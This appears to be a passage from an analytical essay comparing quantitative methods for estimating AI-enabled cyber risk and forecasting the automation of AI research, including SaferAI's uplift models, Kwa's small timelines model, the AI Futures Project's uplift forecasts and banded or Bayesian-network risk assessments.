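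For the other eight models, the team used an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five specialists with different backgrounds, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. One human expert then checked all the resulting uplift values for implausible ones. The simulated specialists also estimated values for the ransomware model, which allowed a comparison with the human experts. Their estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attacks and the cost of each, were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human experts' estimate of how much AI increases total damage was much larger, in places by more than a factor of ten, even though the two groups agreed closely on the steps of an attack.

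*Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that simulated experts, if they work for risk estimation, would be cheap and fast enough to make thousands of estimates as threats change, and that a reviewer could audit the process. This matters because SaferAI needed thousands of estimates for its nine models. But rerunning a simulated panel tests only whether it gives the same answers again. SaferAI's simulated specialists agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps because one AI system played all five. They also sometimes predicted less uplift from a stronger AI system than from a weaker one, which makes no sense when the stronger one can do everything the weaker one can. Eight of the nine models depend on simulated estimates, but the team has compared simulated estimates with human ones only for the ninth.

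### What the models produced

The last step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picks one expert at random and draws every value from that expert's ranges, so no run mixes one expert's view of the attackers with another's view of the damage. The model then multiplies the values, treating the four factors as independent.

The table gives the simulated specialists' most likely values for the ransomware model, next to the team's baseline. "Top scores" refers to an AI system that can reliably do almost every task on both benchmarks.

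| Parameter | Without AI | AI of October 2025 | AI with top scores | 90% range at top scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 10 | 12 | 18 | 5 to 64 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 | 72 to 712 |
| Getting into the network | 60% | 66% | 77% | 25% to 92% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% | 23% to 90% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% | 26% to 95% |
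| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% | 46% to 89% |
| Causing the final disruption | 80% | 82% | 84% | 69% to 95% |
| Victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% | 12% to 62% |

With the AI of October 2025, the most likely damage is $103 million a year, with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. With top scores, it is $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion. (The $102 million baseline is not comparable with either, because it comes from multiplying most likely values rather than from a simulation.) The most likely damage nearly doubles, but the top of each range is roughly 100 or more times the bottom. Some of the uncertainty, such as how many groups exist, is common to both estimates, so the increase may be better known than either total. The team suggests using the results for comparisons and advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

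With the AI of October 2025, estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in invoice fraud through phishing. It fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated specialists attributed this to AI tools of the time hindering skilled attackers more than helping them. The team found that the shape of the specialists' ranges was a second cause. Suppose the baseline number of attackers is most likely 10, with limits of 1 and 40. The team's formula gives the most likely value four times the weight of each limit, so the average is 13.5. If a simulated specialist then raises the most likely value to 11 but narrows the limits to 8 and 14, the average falls to 11. AI then appears to reduce the number of attackers, although the specialist meant to show an increase.

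### Why the team thinks the detail is worth its cost

This last example is a good argument for detail. A single figure showing that AI makes espionage less damaging would have been hard to explain. Because the model had parts, the team could look for those that had fallen and find out why. But a model with fewer parts would have had fewer ranges to get wrong, and multiplication turns small errors into large ones. If ten factors are each 5% too low, their product is 40% too low.

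One reason Murray and colleagues give for splitting a model into narrow parameters is that benchmarks measure narrow abilities, so each result can inform a matching parameter. Test results can also inform a direct estimate. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems reached several stated capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. This estimate is easy to understand and draws on five times as many specialists as SaferAI's. But a reader can't tell whether the specialists expected more people to try or more of them to succeed. Including a result from another test would require a new survey, whereas SaferAI could revise only the parameters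 that the result affects.

A detailed model also shows where attackers fail. In the ransomware baseline, the four hardest steps are running malicious code, getting in, spreading and gaining higher privileges. Together they reduce the chance of success to 14%, and the remaining steps reduce it to 6.4%. But these four aren't necessarily the best steps to reinforce, because the chances multiply, so halving the chance of success at any step halves the expected damage. Defenders gain more from knowing which steps AI is about to make easier.

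The team divides the total increase among the parameters in proportion to the logarithm of each one's gain. If AI doubles the number of attackers and raises their chance of success by 41%, the total rises to 2.8 times its original level, and the growth in attackers accounts for two thirds of the increase. By this measure, none of the four main factors dominates across the nine models. Five steps stand out: getting in, running code, gaining privileges, spreading and the final disruption. In the ransomware model, though, these are the only technical steps whose uplift the team asked about, so the ranking partly reflects the choice of questions. This effect is probably small, since a step that already succeeds 85% of the time can improve by at most 18%.

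Detail should also make it easier to learn from a wrong prediction. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses stay flat, researchers can use its separate parameters to check attackers, attempts and losses one by one. One of Murray and colleagues' models offers a test of this kind. It predicts that once AI systems reach top scores on BountyBench, each ransomware group will make many more attacks, a large enough increase for security companies to notice. The clarity of this test depends on whose estimates go into the model. The simulated specialists' most likely value rises only from 200 attempts to 250, a change that normal swings in crime could hide. AI systems and attack statistics are also both changing quickly, so it is hard to attribute changes in one to the other. The team also hopes to register predictions before trials of AI assistance.

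### Where the method runs into trouble

Several of the difficulties that Murray and colleagues report come from splitting an attack into steps, and a coarser model would avoid them. For example, an attacker who has not found a target and gathered tools never launches an attack, so the model gives these preparatory steps a 100% chance of success. But they can be done well or badly, and AI may help a lot with doing them well. Experts must remember to include that benefit in the later steps. With a single parameter for the whole attack, better preparation would raise the chance of success. Partial success causes similar trouble, because each step in the model can only succeed or fail.

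Help with planning is even harder to assign to a single step, because an AI system that advises an attacker on what to do next improves the whole attack. The team expects BountyBench to capture some of this help, since its tasks take several stages. A single estimate of the whole attack's chance of success could include all of it, but nobody could then see how much of the estimate was due to planning.

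Some attackers repeat the same kind of step many times, and the expert has to estimate a single probability that covers every repetition. Others carry out only part of a crime. One of the nine scenarios follows a criminal who steals passwords and sells them, but most of the harm comes later, when a buyer uses them. The team modelled the theft in detail and the later harm roughly. A model of the whole trade would not need a boundary between the theft and the later harm.

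Narrow scenarios also leave gaps. The team kept narrowing its scenarios to make them easier to estimate, and the nine together do not add up to the total damage from cyberattacks. Someone deciding whether to release an AI system would want to know that total. A few broad scenarios would cover more for the same effort, but each would be harder to estimate.

Using fewer parts would not help with missing data. Criminals don't publish their failures and many victims keep quiet, so a direct estimate of total damage would have the same gaps in its evidence, and they would be harder to see. A direct estimate would not help much with extreme losses either. The experts gave ranges for average damage, which probably understates the contribution of rare, enormous attacks, and the team recommends modelling those separately. The models also assume that defences stay as they are and that attackers can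 get past an AI system's safeguards. Experts estimating total damage directly could allow for changes in both, but a reader would not know whether they had.

Attacks of a new kind are the hardest to estimate. If amateurs have never attacked a certain type of industrial plant, the baseline has no attackers and no attempts, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. The modeller has to choose a figure without historical data. An attack that nobody has imagined has no scenario to model. A direct estimate of all cyber damage has the advantage that it could include an allowance for such attacks, but the allowance would be a guess. Murray and colleagues accepted the omission because they expected new kinds of attack to be a fairly small part of the risk over the following 12 months. They made that judgement in December 2025, so anyone who uses the models after 2026 will have to make it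 again.

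## The case for few parameters

Each of SaferAI's experts had to supply 200 numbers a round, and the AI Futures Project guessed many of the 33 numbers in its model. Thomas Kwa found the AI Futures Model very complex when he wrote a summary of it, so he spent about 15 hours building a smaller one to see how much a forecast depends on that kind of detail. The smaller model's median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. METR's note on the smaller model concludes that the larger model's findings are "fairly robust to simplifications".

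### Two equations

The first equation gives the speed of software progress:

S′ = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is software efficiency and S′ is how fast it rises. L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI systems can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so if AI systems do 90% of the tasks, ten people can put as much labour into each remaining one as 100 people could before. The exponents α and ζ set how strongly research output responds to labour and to computing power, and β sets how quickly software gets harder to improve.

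The second equation gives the automated share:

f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E ÷ (C × S))^v)

C × S is effective compute, and E is the amount of it at which AI systems can do half the tasks. The exponent v sets how quickly automation spreads as effective compute grows. The equations form a loop, because better software automates more tasks, which frees people to improve the software.

Kwa does not itemise his eight parameters, but his list of inputs has eight entries:

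| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| f in January 2026 (this fixes E) | 25% to 50% |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's part of that sum, α ÷ (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| L | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| C | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly, from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

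The range for 1/v is wider than it looks because 1/v is an exponent. Effective compute must rise by a factor of e^(1/v) to take automation from 50% to 73%, and that factor is 4.5 at the low end of the range and 67 at the high end. Kwa calls his inputs educated guesses, taken from other timelines models and from asking around. A Monte Carlo simulation draws each uncertain input independently, with values near the middle of a range more likely than those near the edges.

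### One run in numbers

The table below shows a single run with every parameter set to the midpoint of its range. Computing power and software efficiency both start at 1. Computing power doubles in 2029 and again in 2030, then grows slightly more slowly each year.

| Start of year | Computing power | Software efficiency | Tasks automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | 1 | 37.5% |
| 2027 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 59% |
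| 2028 | 6.8 | 19 | 77% |
| 2029 | 18 | 83 | 89% |
| 2030 | 35 | 300 | 94% |
| 2031 | 70 | 930 | 97% |
| 2032 | 140 | 2,600 | 98% |
| 2033 | 270 | 6,900 | 99% |

During the first year, research output rises 2.4-fold, mostly because of the extra computing power. But software becomes 2.7 times harder to improve, so its growth slows from 5-fold a year to 4.3-fold. Automation passes 99% early in 2033, a few months after Kwa's median.

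Changing 1/v alone can move that date by about nine years. The run reaches 99% at the end of 2028 if 1/v is 1.5, the bottom of Kwa's range, and in early 2038 if it is 4.2.

In METR's sensitivity analysis, v and β have the largest effects on the forecast, and the other inputs have modest effects. Even labour's share of research output hardly matters, because labour and computing power are both growing quickly. Setting β to 0.9, which makes software improvement much harder, moves the median only to 2034. Kwa concludes that a date after 2036 would require both a high β and slow automation, but in the run above, slow automation alone produces such a date.

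### Why fewer parameters might be better

Kwa admires the AI Futures Project's attempt to model everything and thinks some of the complexity is unavoidable. But he objects that complex models are harder to understand, more sensitive to their assumptions, and more likely to overfit, meaning they match the available data so closely that they predict new cases badly.

The first objection has the best evidence behind it, which comes from one reader's tests of the small model. He expected the forecast to depend on whether a shortage of labour or computing power could hold research back, as many economists believe. But when he rewrote the first equation to allow for such shortages, the date moved by perhaps two years. When he then switched off software progress altogether, the model still reached 99% automation by 2045, because the projected computing power was enough. So the first equation, which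 contains most of the parameters, matters less than the shape of the automation curve and the projection for computing power. Kwa agreed that the curve was very important and asked for ideas on how to measure it.

A small mistake in the discussion shows how hard it is to keep track of a larger model. Kwa quoted the AI Futures Project's estimate that AI systems were as useful as having 1.6 times as many software engineers. Lifland asked where the number came from. Kwa had taken it from the project's own website, which nobody had updated after a late change to 1.8.

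Overfitting is harder to assess. Neither model is fitted to a long record of automation, because there isn't one. The greater danger is that authors adjust their guesses until the output looks reasonable to them. They can do this with eight parameters, but they have more room to do it with 33.

Kwa also objected to parameters that nobody can measure, above all the doubling difficulty growth factor. In his own model, changing 1/v moves the result of the run above by about nine years, less than half of the 21 years by which the growth factor could move the larger model's forecast, and researchers could measure v by repeatedly studying how much AI systems help them.

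Forecasters have also done fairly well with very little structure. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) says that forecasters usually predict AI timelines by extending a line on a graph, and that this somehow works well enough to be state of the art. It identifies a weakness in the method: forecasters extend whatever is easy to measure, though they want to know how close AI systems are to doing AI research.

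### What Kwa left out, and the cost

Most of the savings come from six simplifications.

| Left out | What Kwa assumes instead | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Early taste is part of coding, and later taste is ignored | No forecast of how fast AI advances after automation |
| Time horizons | Rough estimates of the share of work automated | No use of the best-measured trend |
| Full automation | The share approaches 100% without reaching it | No date for an Automated Coder, only for 99% |
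| Substitution between tasks | Unautomated tasks hold up everything else | Probably understates how much AI systems help |
| Slow or expensive AI work | Automated tasks never cause a delay | Overstates the help if AI labour is scarce |
| A ceiling on what labour alone can achieve | Unlimited labour gives unlimited progress | Unreliable if labour far outgrows computing power |

The first drawback is the most serious, because people who worry about catastrophe want to know how long they would have between automated research and superintelligence. Kwa also leaves out AI's effects on the wider economy, which could pay for more chips, but so does the AI Futures Model.

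Lifland's team included the ceiling on labour because unlimited progress from unlimited staff seemed implausible to them. Kwa was less sure, pointing out that an infinite workforce could do a training run by hand and write down the best possible AI system without using a computer. More practically, he argued that the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10-fold to 100-fold over the period, too little to affect the result much. Lifland accepted this for Kwa's model but not for his own, the AI Futures Model, because it allows AI systems to do all the coding, after which the supply of labour is no longer tied to the number of people.

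Kwa meant some of these choices to be conservative, so that the model would err towards late dates. He writes that only the missing ceiling biases it towards early dates, but the assumption that automated tasks never cause a delay seems to do so too.

### Where the uncertainty went

Most of the model's simulations reach 99% automation by the early to mid 2030s. Lifland thought the model's probability of this happening before 2040 was implausibly high, and asked how the output related to Kwa's overall view. Kwa replied that his view was "definitely more uncertain". He had no well-considered probabilities, and thought he might need to build additional simple models for cases where progress is slow.

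The commenter who had defended the larger model's wide range worried that people become overconfident when they see a precise output. Kwa thought modellers shouldn't widen their ranges artificially to match their overall view. If a model's range differs from the modeller's overall view, the model is probably missing something, and the modeller has to decide whether it is worth adding.

Kwa is right that padding a range would make the model harder to check, because the padded range would no longer match its label. But the commenter's worry applies to anyone who sees the graph without reading the discussion beneath it. Kwa could have addressed this by publishing his own wider range next to the model's.

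The AI Futures Project does publish both, and its figures show that a large model can be overconfident too. With one author's settings, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these forecasts were too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for unknown factors.

The two sides also disagreed about which part of a model should represent the uncertainty. Kwa thought the larger model's uncertainty about time horizons all reduces to uncertainty about the effective compute needed to automate coding. He preferred to ask whether the automation curve holds, meaning whether later tasks will be as easy to automate as the early ones were. Lifland thought there was too little evidence about present uplift to support that curve or any other. An S-curve extrapolates the automation of later tasks from that of earlier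 ones, so no value within Kwa's ranges would capture the possibility that the last few percent of research are unusually hard to automate.

### Three parameters

By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project had built a much smaller model of its own. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Subtracting 1 leaves only the part of the speed-up that comes from AI. The waiting time for an Automated Coder is then:

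months = doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and a required uplift of 20. This gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which is spring 2028 counting from mid-2026. The project calls this calculation the best simple model for this date and says the full model gives similar results.

A reader can find the weak points with a calculator:

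| Change to Kokotajlo's medians | Months to an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Required uplift of 40 | 26 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 |
| Uplift today of 4 | 13 |
| Uplift today of 1.04 | 44 |

Doubling the required uplift adds only five months. This is an advantage over time horizons, where forecasters disagree about the requirement by a factor of more than a thousand. The result is much more sensitive to today's uplift when that uplift is close to 1, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound.

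Kokotajlo's doubling time comes partly from surveys in which Anthropic's employees put their uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4. Taken literally, that is a doubling every two months. The project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the AI system in the second survey was unusually far ahead of the trend, and Kokotajlo settled on 5 in deference to colleagues. The project argues that employees' exaggeration would affect the trend only if it had grown. But the first figure is a median among 30 heavy users and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, so some of the change may come from who answered and how the company averaged the answers.

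The required uplift also depends on the larger model. The full AI Futures Model implies 32 in the median case, and the authors lowered this to 20 because it leaves out less efficient ways of using AI systems for coding. So one of the three parameters summarises a calculation that needs many more parameters.

One reader's more basic objection was that an Automated Coder could replace all of a company's programmers, while uplift measures how much AI systems help the programmers who remain. A 20-fold speed-up might still depend on a person doing one indispensable task. The full model avoids this problem by representing the share of tasks automated. The short formula relies on the assumption that the last human task disappears at about the time uplift reaches 20.

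### How well anyone can measure uplift

Kwa's case for a small model built on uplift depends on measuring uplift well, and the usual experiment has become harder to run. METR (2026) found that more developers were unwilling to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The study was therefore losing the people and tasks for which uplift was probably highest.

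METR (2026) used a cheaper method. It analysed 5,305 records of work that seven of its technical staff did with a coding tool in January 2026, and had an AI system estimate how long each task would have taken without help. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold.

In July, Kwa (2026) tried another small model. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa estimated how much more each researcher was achieving:

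researcher uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time once spent coding)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This version assumes a particular trade-off between coding and other work, so Kwa tried a wide range of alternatives and found that the answer stayed between 2.75 and 2.91. If coding is a poor substitute for the rest of the job, researchers would spend less time on it, and only an enormous speed-up could have produced 8 times as much code. These two effects almost cancel out, partly by luck, because they cancel best when the amount of code increases about 7.4-fold, which is close to 8.

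That range is narrow partly because it leaves out uncertainty about the share of time spent coding. Kwa fixed this share at 50% because that was roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable. The uplift would be 1.9 at 30% and 4.3 at 70%. Kwa says a thorough analysis should vary this number. He also notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

AI systems may also write longer code for the same purpose. In an earlier METR trial, developers added about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the estimate was very uncertain. Adjusting for this and for smaller gains on high-stakes code lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2.

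In his February model, an uplift of 2.8 means that AI systems have automated about 65% of research tasks, a level that the midpoint run reaches only in spring 2027. An uplift of 2 means 50%, which is almost exactly on schedule for mid-2026. The true gap could be larger, because the July figure measures how much faster each researcher works, which speeds up research more than the same multiple of staff would. The measurements therefore can't yet show whether the forecast is on track or at least nine months too slow. So far, Lifland seems right to doubt that measuring uplift can narrow the ranges much.

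### Small models of what comes after automation

Although Kwa's model is silent on the period after automation, other researchers have used small models to ask whether progress would speed up by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start with two variables and add one complication at a time. In their basic version, better software affects further progress in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is, and it makes AI systems more capable, which helps them find improvements. With labour and computing power held fixed, progress accelerates if:

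direct effect + (effect of software on capability × effect of capability on software progress) > 1

Each effect is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. In Kwa's equations, the direct effect is 1 − β and the product in brackets is α × v × f. Acceleration therefore requires α × v × f to exceed β. Within his ranges, α × v × f is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so his model cannot accelerate unless inputs grow.

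The first version of Kwa's note attributed this to the model's structure, which it said made such growth impossible. METR (2026) posted a revision a day later that attributed it partly to the choice of parameters, and the algebra supports the revision. Because the model has only eight parameters, a reader can check this on paper. But the algebra also shows that Kwa's choice of ranges had determined the answer to an important question before the simulation began.

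Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close the real world is to the threshold. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived, and they think it has been rising. Two of them, in a 2026 note for METR, call the calibration "very loose". They are least sure how much a more capable AI system speeds up software progress, which is again a question about uplift.

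*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reduces the same question to a single ratio. The numerator is the research productivity that a gain in capability could add, multiplied by the fraction that survives testing, training and deployment. The denominator is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of AI systems if the ratio is above 1, and the effect fades if it is below 1.

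Burtsev's ratio doesn't include the speed of progress. A company could advance quickly just by buying more chips while the ratio stayed below 1, or the ratio could pass 1 without any visible change in pace. Someone watching benchmark scores could not tell the two cases apart, so he recommends measuring how much each generation of AI systems contributes to the next. His simulations place AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8 on a scale where 1 is the limit of current methods, but these values are only illustrative, and he offers no dates.

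## The case for coarse bands and for several models at once

Even a model with three parameters needs an estimate for each, and for many AI risks nobody has a defensible one. One response is to ask assessors only for the right power of ten. Another is to build several rough models and see where their results agree. Supporters of both approaches think no single level of detail suits every question.

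### Rating risks by powers of ten

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the method nuclear engineers use to estimate the chance of a reactor accident. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each fails, and combine the rates. But nobody can divide a neural network into parts like that, and an AI system may fail in ways nobody mapped in advance. Assessors therefore place likelihood and severity in bands, each covering a factor of ten. They record the evidence and assumptions behind every choice, and a workbook combines the ratings into a report card.

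These assessors use the time they save on numbers to cover the possible scenarios more thoroughly. SaferAI chose nine scenarios, whereas these assessors work through a list of what an AI system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forward from the system's abilities and backward from possible harms. The method therefore divides scenarios finely even though its parameters are coarse.

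Likelihood has three factors: the dangerous capability exists, someone misuses it, and the misuse causes harm. Suppose an assessor is rating the yearly chance that someone uses an AI system to shut down a city's water supply. With invented figures, the rating might look like this:

| Factor | Band | Middle of the band |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system has the capability | 10% to 100% | 32% |
| Someone misuses it, if it exists | 1% to 10% | 3.2% |
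| The misuse shuts off the water | 1% to 10% | 3.2% |

The middle of a band is the geometric mean of its two ends. The three middles multiply to 0.03%, so the likelihood goes in the band from 0.01% to 0.1%. If a shutdown would cost between $100 million and $1 billion, the expected damage is between $10,000 and $1 million a year.

The final band looks more certain than the inputs justify. Multiplying the three lowest values gives 0.001%, and multiplying the three highest gives 1%, a thousandfold range. If the three factors are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its band on a logarithmic scale, the true likelihood falls outside the rated band one time in three.

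Bands also hide changes. In SaferAI's ransomware model, better AI raised the most likely damage from $103 million a year to $196 million. Both figures fall in the band from $100 million to $1 billion, so a banded rating would show no effect. SaferAI's 90% range around the first figure was wider than two whole bands, which is an argument for using bands. But the increase may be less uncertain than either total, and the band discards it.

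Safeguards have the same problem. A safeguard that halves a risk moves it into a lower band only about 30% of the time, so a developer could make several real improvements without changing its rating. A reviewer also has less to dispute, because an assessor can be wrong by a factor of five and still choose the right band.

### A network for judging whether a risk is too high

AI companies' safety policies often set a limit at the point where an AI system gives attackers "meaningful" or "significant" help. In January 2026, some months before they published the workshop's findings, Jackson, Raman and colleagues proposed in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* to replace such words with probabilities, using a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of variables, called nodes, with arrows showing which ones influence which. Each node has a few possible states and a table giving the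 probability of each state for every combination of its inputs' states.

A very small network, again with invented figures, might estimate whether losses from phishing will double within a year. It has two inputs. There is a 60% chance that AI-written messages are as persuasive as an expert's, and a 70% chance that email filters keep up. The table then needs four probabilities that losses double:

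| | Filters keep up | Filters fall behind |
|---|---|---|
| Messages as persuasive as an expert's | 10% | 50% |
| Messages less persuasive | 2% | 15% |

Weighting the four entries by the probability of each combination gives a 16% chance that losses double. If a new test shows that the messages are as persuasive as an expert's, only the top row applies and the chance rises to 22%. The analyst can also reason backward. If losses had doubled before anyone ran that test, the probability that filters had fallen behind would rise from 30% to 69%.

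When a risk is close to a company's limit, a single guess can decide whether a release goes ahead. Suppose the company has promised to pause a release if the chance goes above 20%. The new test would trigger the pause. But if the expert who filled in the table had written 40% instead of 50%, the result would be 19% and the release would go ahead.

Good evidence supports some inputs. In one trial that Jackson and colleagues cite, 54% of people clicked on the links in fully automated phishing messages, about the same as for messages from human experts and far above the 12% for traditional attacks. Where data are scarce, the modeller can treat an expert's opinion as a small imaginary sample. For example, an estimate of 30% with a weight of ten cases counts as three successes in ten. If 40 real cases then include 20 successes, the estimate becomes 23 out of 50, or 46%.

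### How the tables grow

The phishing network in the January proposal includes a node for how much AI has increased the volume of attacks, with four possible states. The number of probabilities such a node needs is:

(states of the node − 1) × (states of each input)^(number of inputs)

The modeller can leave out one state because the probabilities for each combination have to add up to 100%. If the inputs have as many states as the node itself, the table grows like this:

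| Number of inputs | Two states each | Four states each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 48 |
| 3 | 8 | 192 |
| 4 | 16 | 768 |
| 5 | 32 | 3,072 |

SaferAI asked each of its experts for 200 numbers a round to cover a whole attack. One four-state node with four inputs would need almost four times as many.

Using two states instead of four makes the table much smaller, but a node that can only succeed or fail can't represent partial success. A modeller can also reduce the number of parameters by adding intermediate nodes. If one new node summarises the first two inputs and another summarises the other two, the network needs three tables of 48 numbers, or 144 in total instead of 768. This assumes that each pair of inputs affects the result only through its summary.

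This work is worth taking on because risks are connected. SaferAI multiplied its main factors as if they were independent, although an AI system good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop paper that the number of possible connections grows quickly, from 10 pairs among five parameters to 45 among ten. By the same arithmetic, the 16 parameters of SaferAI's ransomware model form 120 pairs, and the AI Futures Model's 33 form 528. Modelling the connections adds parameters, which can be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of including them.

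A network also can't contain a loop unless the modeller extends it, so it is awkward for representing attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. Under the January proposal, researchers would start with small or medium-sized networks on narrow questions. The proposal leaves open whether they should eventually build one large network or several separate ones. It also says that no network can determine how much risk is tolerable, since society must decide that.

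### What the workshop concluded about detail

The 22 experts at the workshop doubted that current data justify more complexity. Evidence about AI misuse is sparse and often biased, and experts' estimates may not match what attackers do. A detailed model built on such evidence can look accurate while depending heavily on assumptions that nobody can support. Participants suggested combining many weak sources of evidence to get at least the order of magnitude right, which is close to the precision that Wisakanto and colleagues' bands provide.

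They largely agreed that the field will need several models, partly because different decisions require different things from a model. A model used to judge whether a risk has crossed a threshold has to be clear about what happens near the threshold, and Jackson and colleagues think it may need cautious assumptions and upper bounds. A model used to choose between safeguards has to represent the causes that each safeguard would act on, and a lower bound or a rough direction may be enough. Jackson and colleagues warn that using one model for both purposes can distort the answers.

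The total from SaferAI's nine scenarios is closer to a lower bound, which can show that a risk is above a limit but not that it is below one. The scenarios can still help a defender choose between better backups and better staff training, because the model includes the steps that those measures affect.

The other reason for having several models is to compare their answers. If models with different assumptions give similar results, that increases confidence, and if they disagree, researchers learn which assumptions matter. The workshop paper goes further and argues that agreement about which safeguard is best may matter more for decisions than getting the size of the risk right. Consider two invented models that differ twentyfold:

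| Yearly damage | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| No new safeguard | $100 million | $2 billion |
| Safeguard A | $40 million | $1 billion |
| Safeguard B | $70 million | $1.5 billion |
| Safeguard C | $90 million | $1.8 billion |

Both models rank A first, B second and C third, so an organisation that can afford only one safeguard should choose A without waiting for the modellers to agree. How many safeguards to buy depends on the size of the risk as well as the ranking. If each safeguard costs $50 million a year, only A is worth buying under the first model, while all three are worth buying under the second. A regulator with a limit of $1 billion would also need to know which model was right.

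Agreement between models on a ranking of safeguards can also be weak evidence that the ranking is right. In a model that multiplies its factors, a safeguard that cuts any factor by 60% cuts the damage by 60%, whatever the other numbers are. Two such models will therefore produce the same ranking if both use the same experts' estimates of those percentages.

### Three methods in one forecast

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project tried combining methods. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used time horizons, coding uplift and the leading AI company's revenue to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive. The revenue method relates revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the authors guessed how much revenue a company would have when it reached the milestone.

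Each author weighted the methods, and the model pools the simulations from each method in proportion to those weights. Pooling preserves disagreement better than averaging dates. If one method predicted 2028 and another 2040, the pooled forecast would have two peaks, while the average would be 2034, which neither method predicted.

Uplift received the most weight. It got 49.9% in Kokotajlo's forecast, according to figures a reader copied from the AI Futures Project's website. The authors thought the uplift an Automated Coder would need was clearer than the time horizon or revenue it would need. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift, and they measure coding ability more directly than revenue does. Some readers trusted the revenue method least, because competition can hold revenue down while AI systems improve, and financing deals can push it up when the systems don't improve.

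All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found striking because he had guessed the parameters without working out the results. The AI Futures Project took the agreement as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident. He also noted that events were moving at about 75% of the speed in the AI 2027 scenario, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027, fairly close to the other three dates.

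The authors agreed with one another much less. Their final forecasts, after personal adjustments, were:

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They used the same equations and had access to the same evidence, so most of this spread comes from their judgement about parameters and about what the model leaves out. Someone who saw only the agreement between Kokotajlo's three methods would have greatly underestimated the uncertainty.

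### How much agreement is worth

Several models are most useful when their errors are unrelated. If n models are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical), averaging them is worth as much as averaging this many independent models:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.8, three models are worth 1.15 independent ones, and ten are worth 1.22. Nobody has measured this correlation for models of AI, but there are reasons to think it is high. The AI Futures Project's three methods all use the same projections for computing power and staff, so a mistake in those projections would affect all three. The uplift trend comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's employees, and the authors also looked to Anthropic when estimating revenue growth. In each forecast, one person chose the parameters for all three methods. The authors admit that they may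 have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simplified uplift model before setting his uplift parameters.

Kwa's July estimate of researcher uplift is a clearer case. His variants agree closely, but they all start from Anthropic's figure of 8 times as much code, so their agreement is no evidence that the figure is right or that it means what he assumes.

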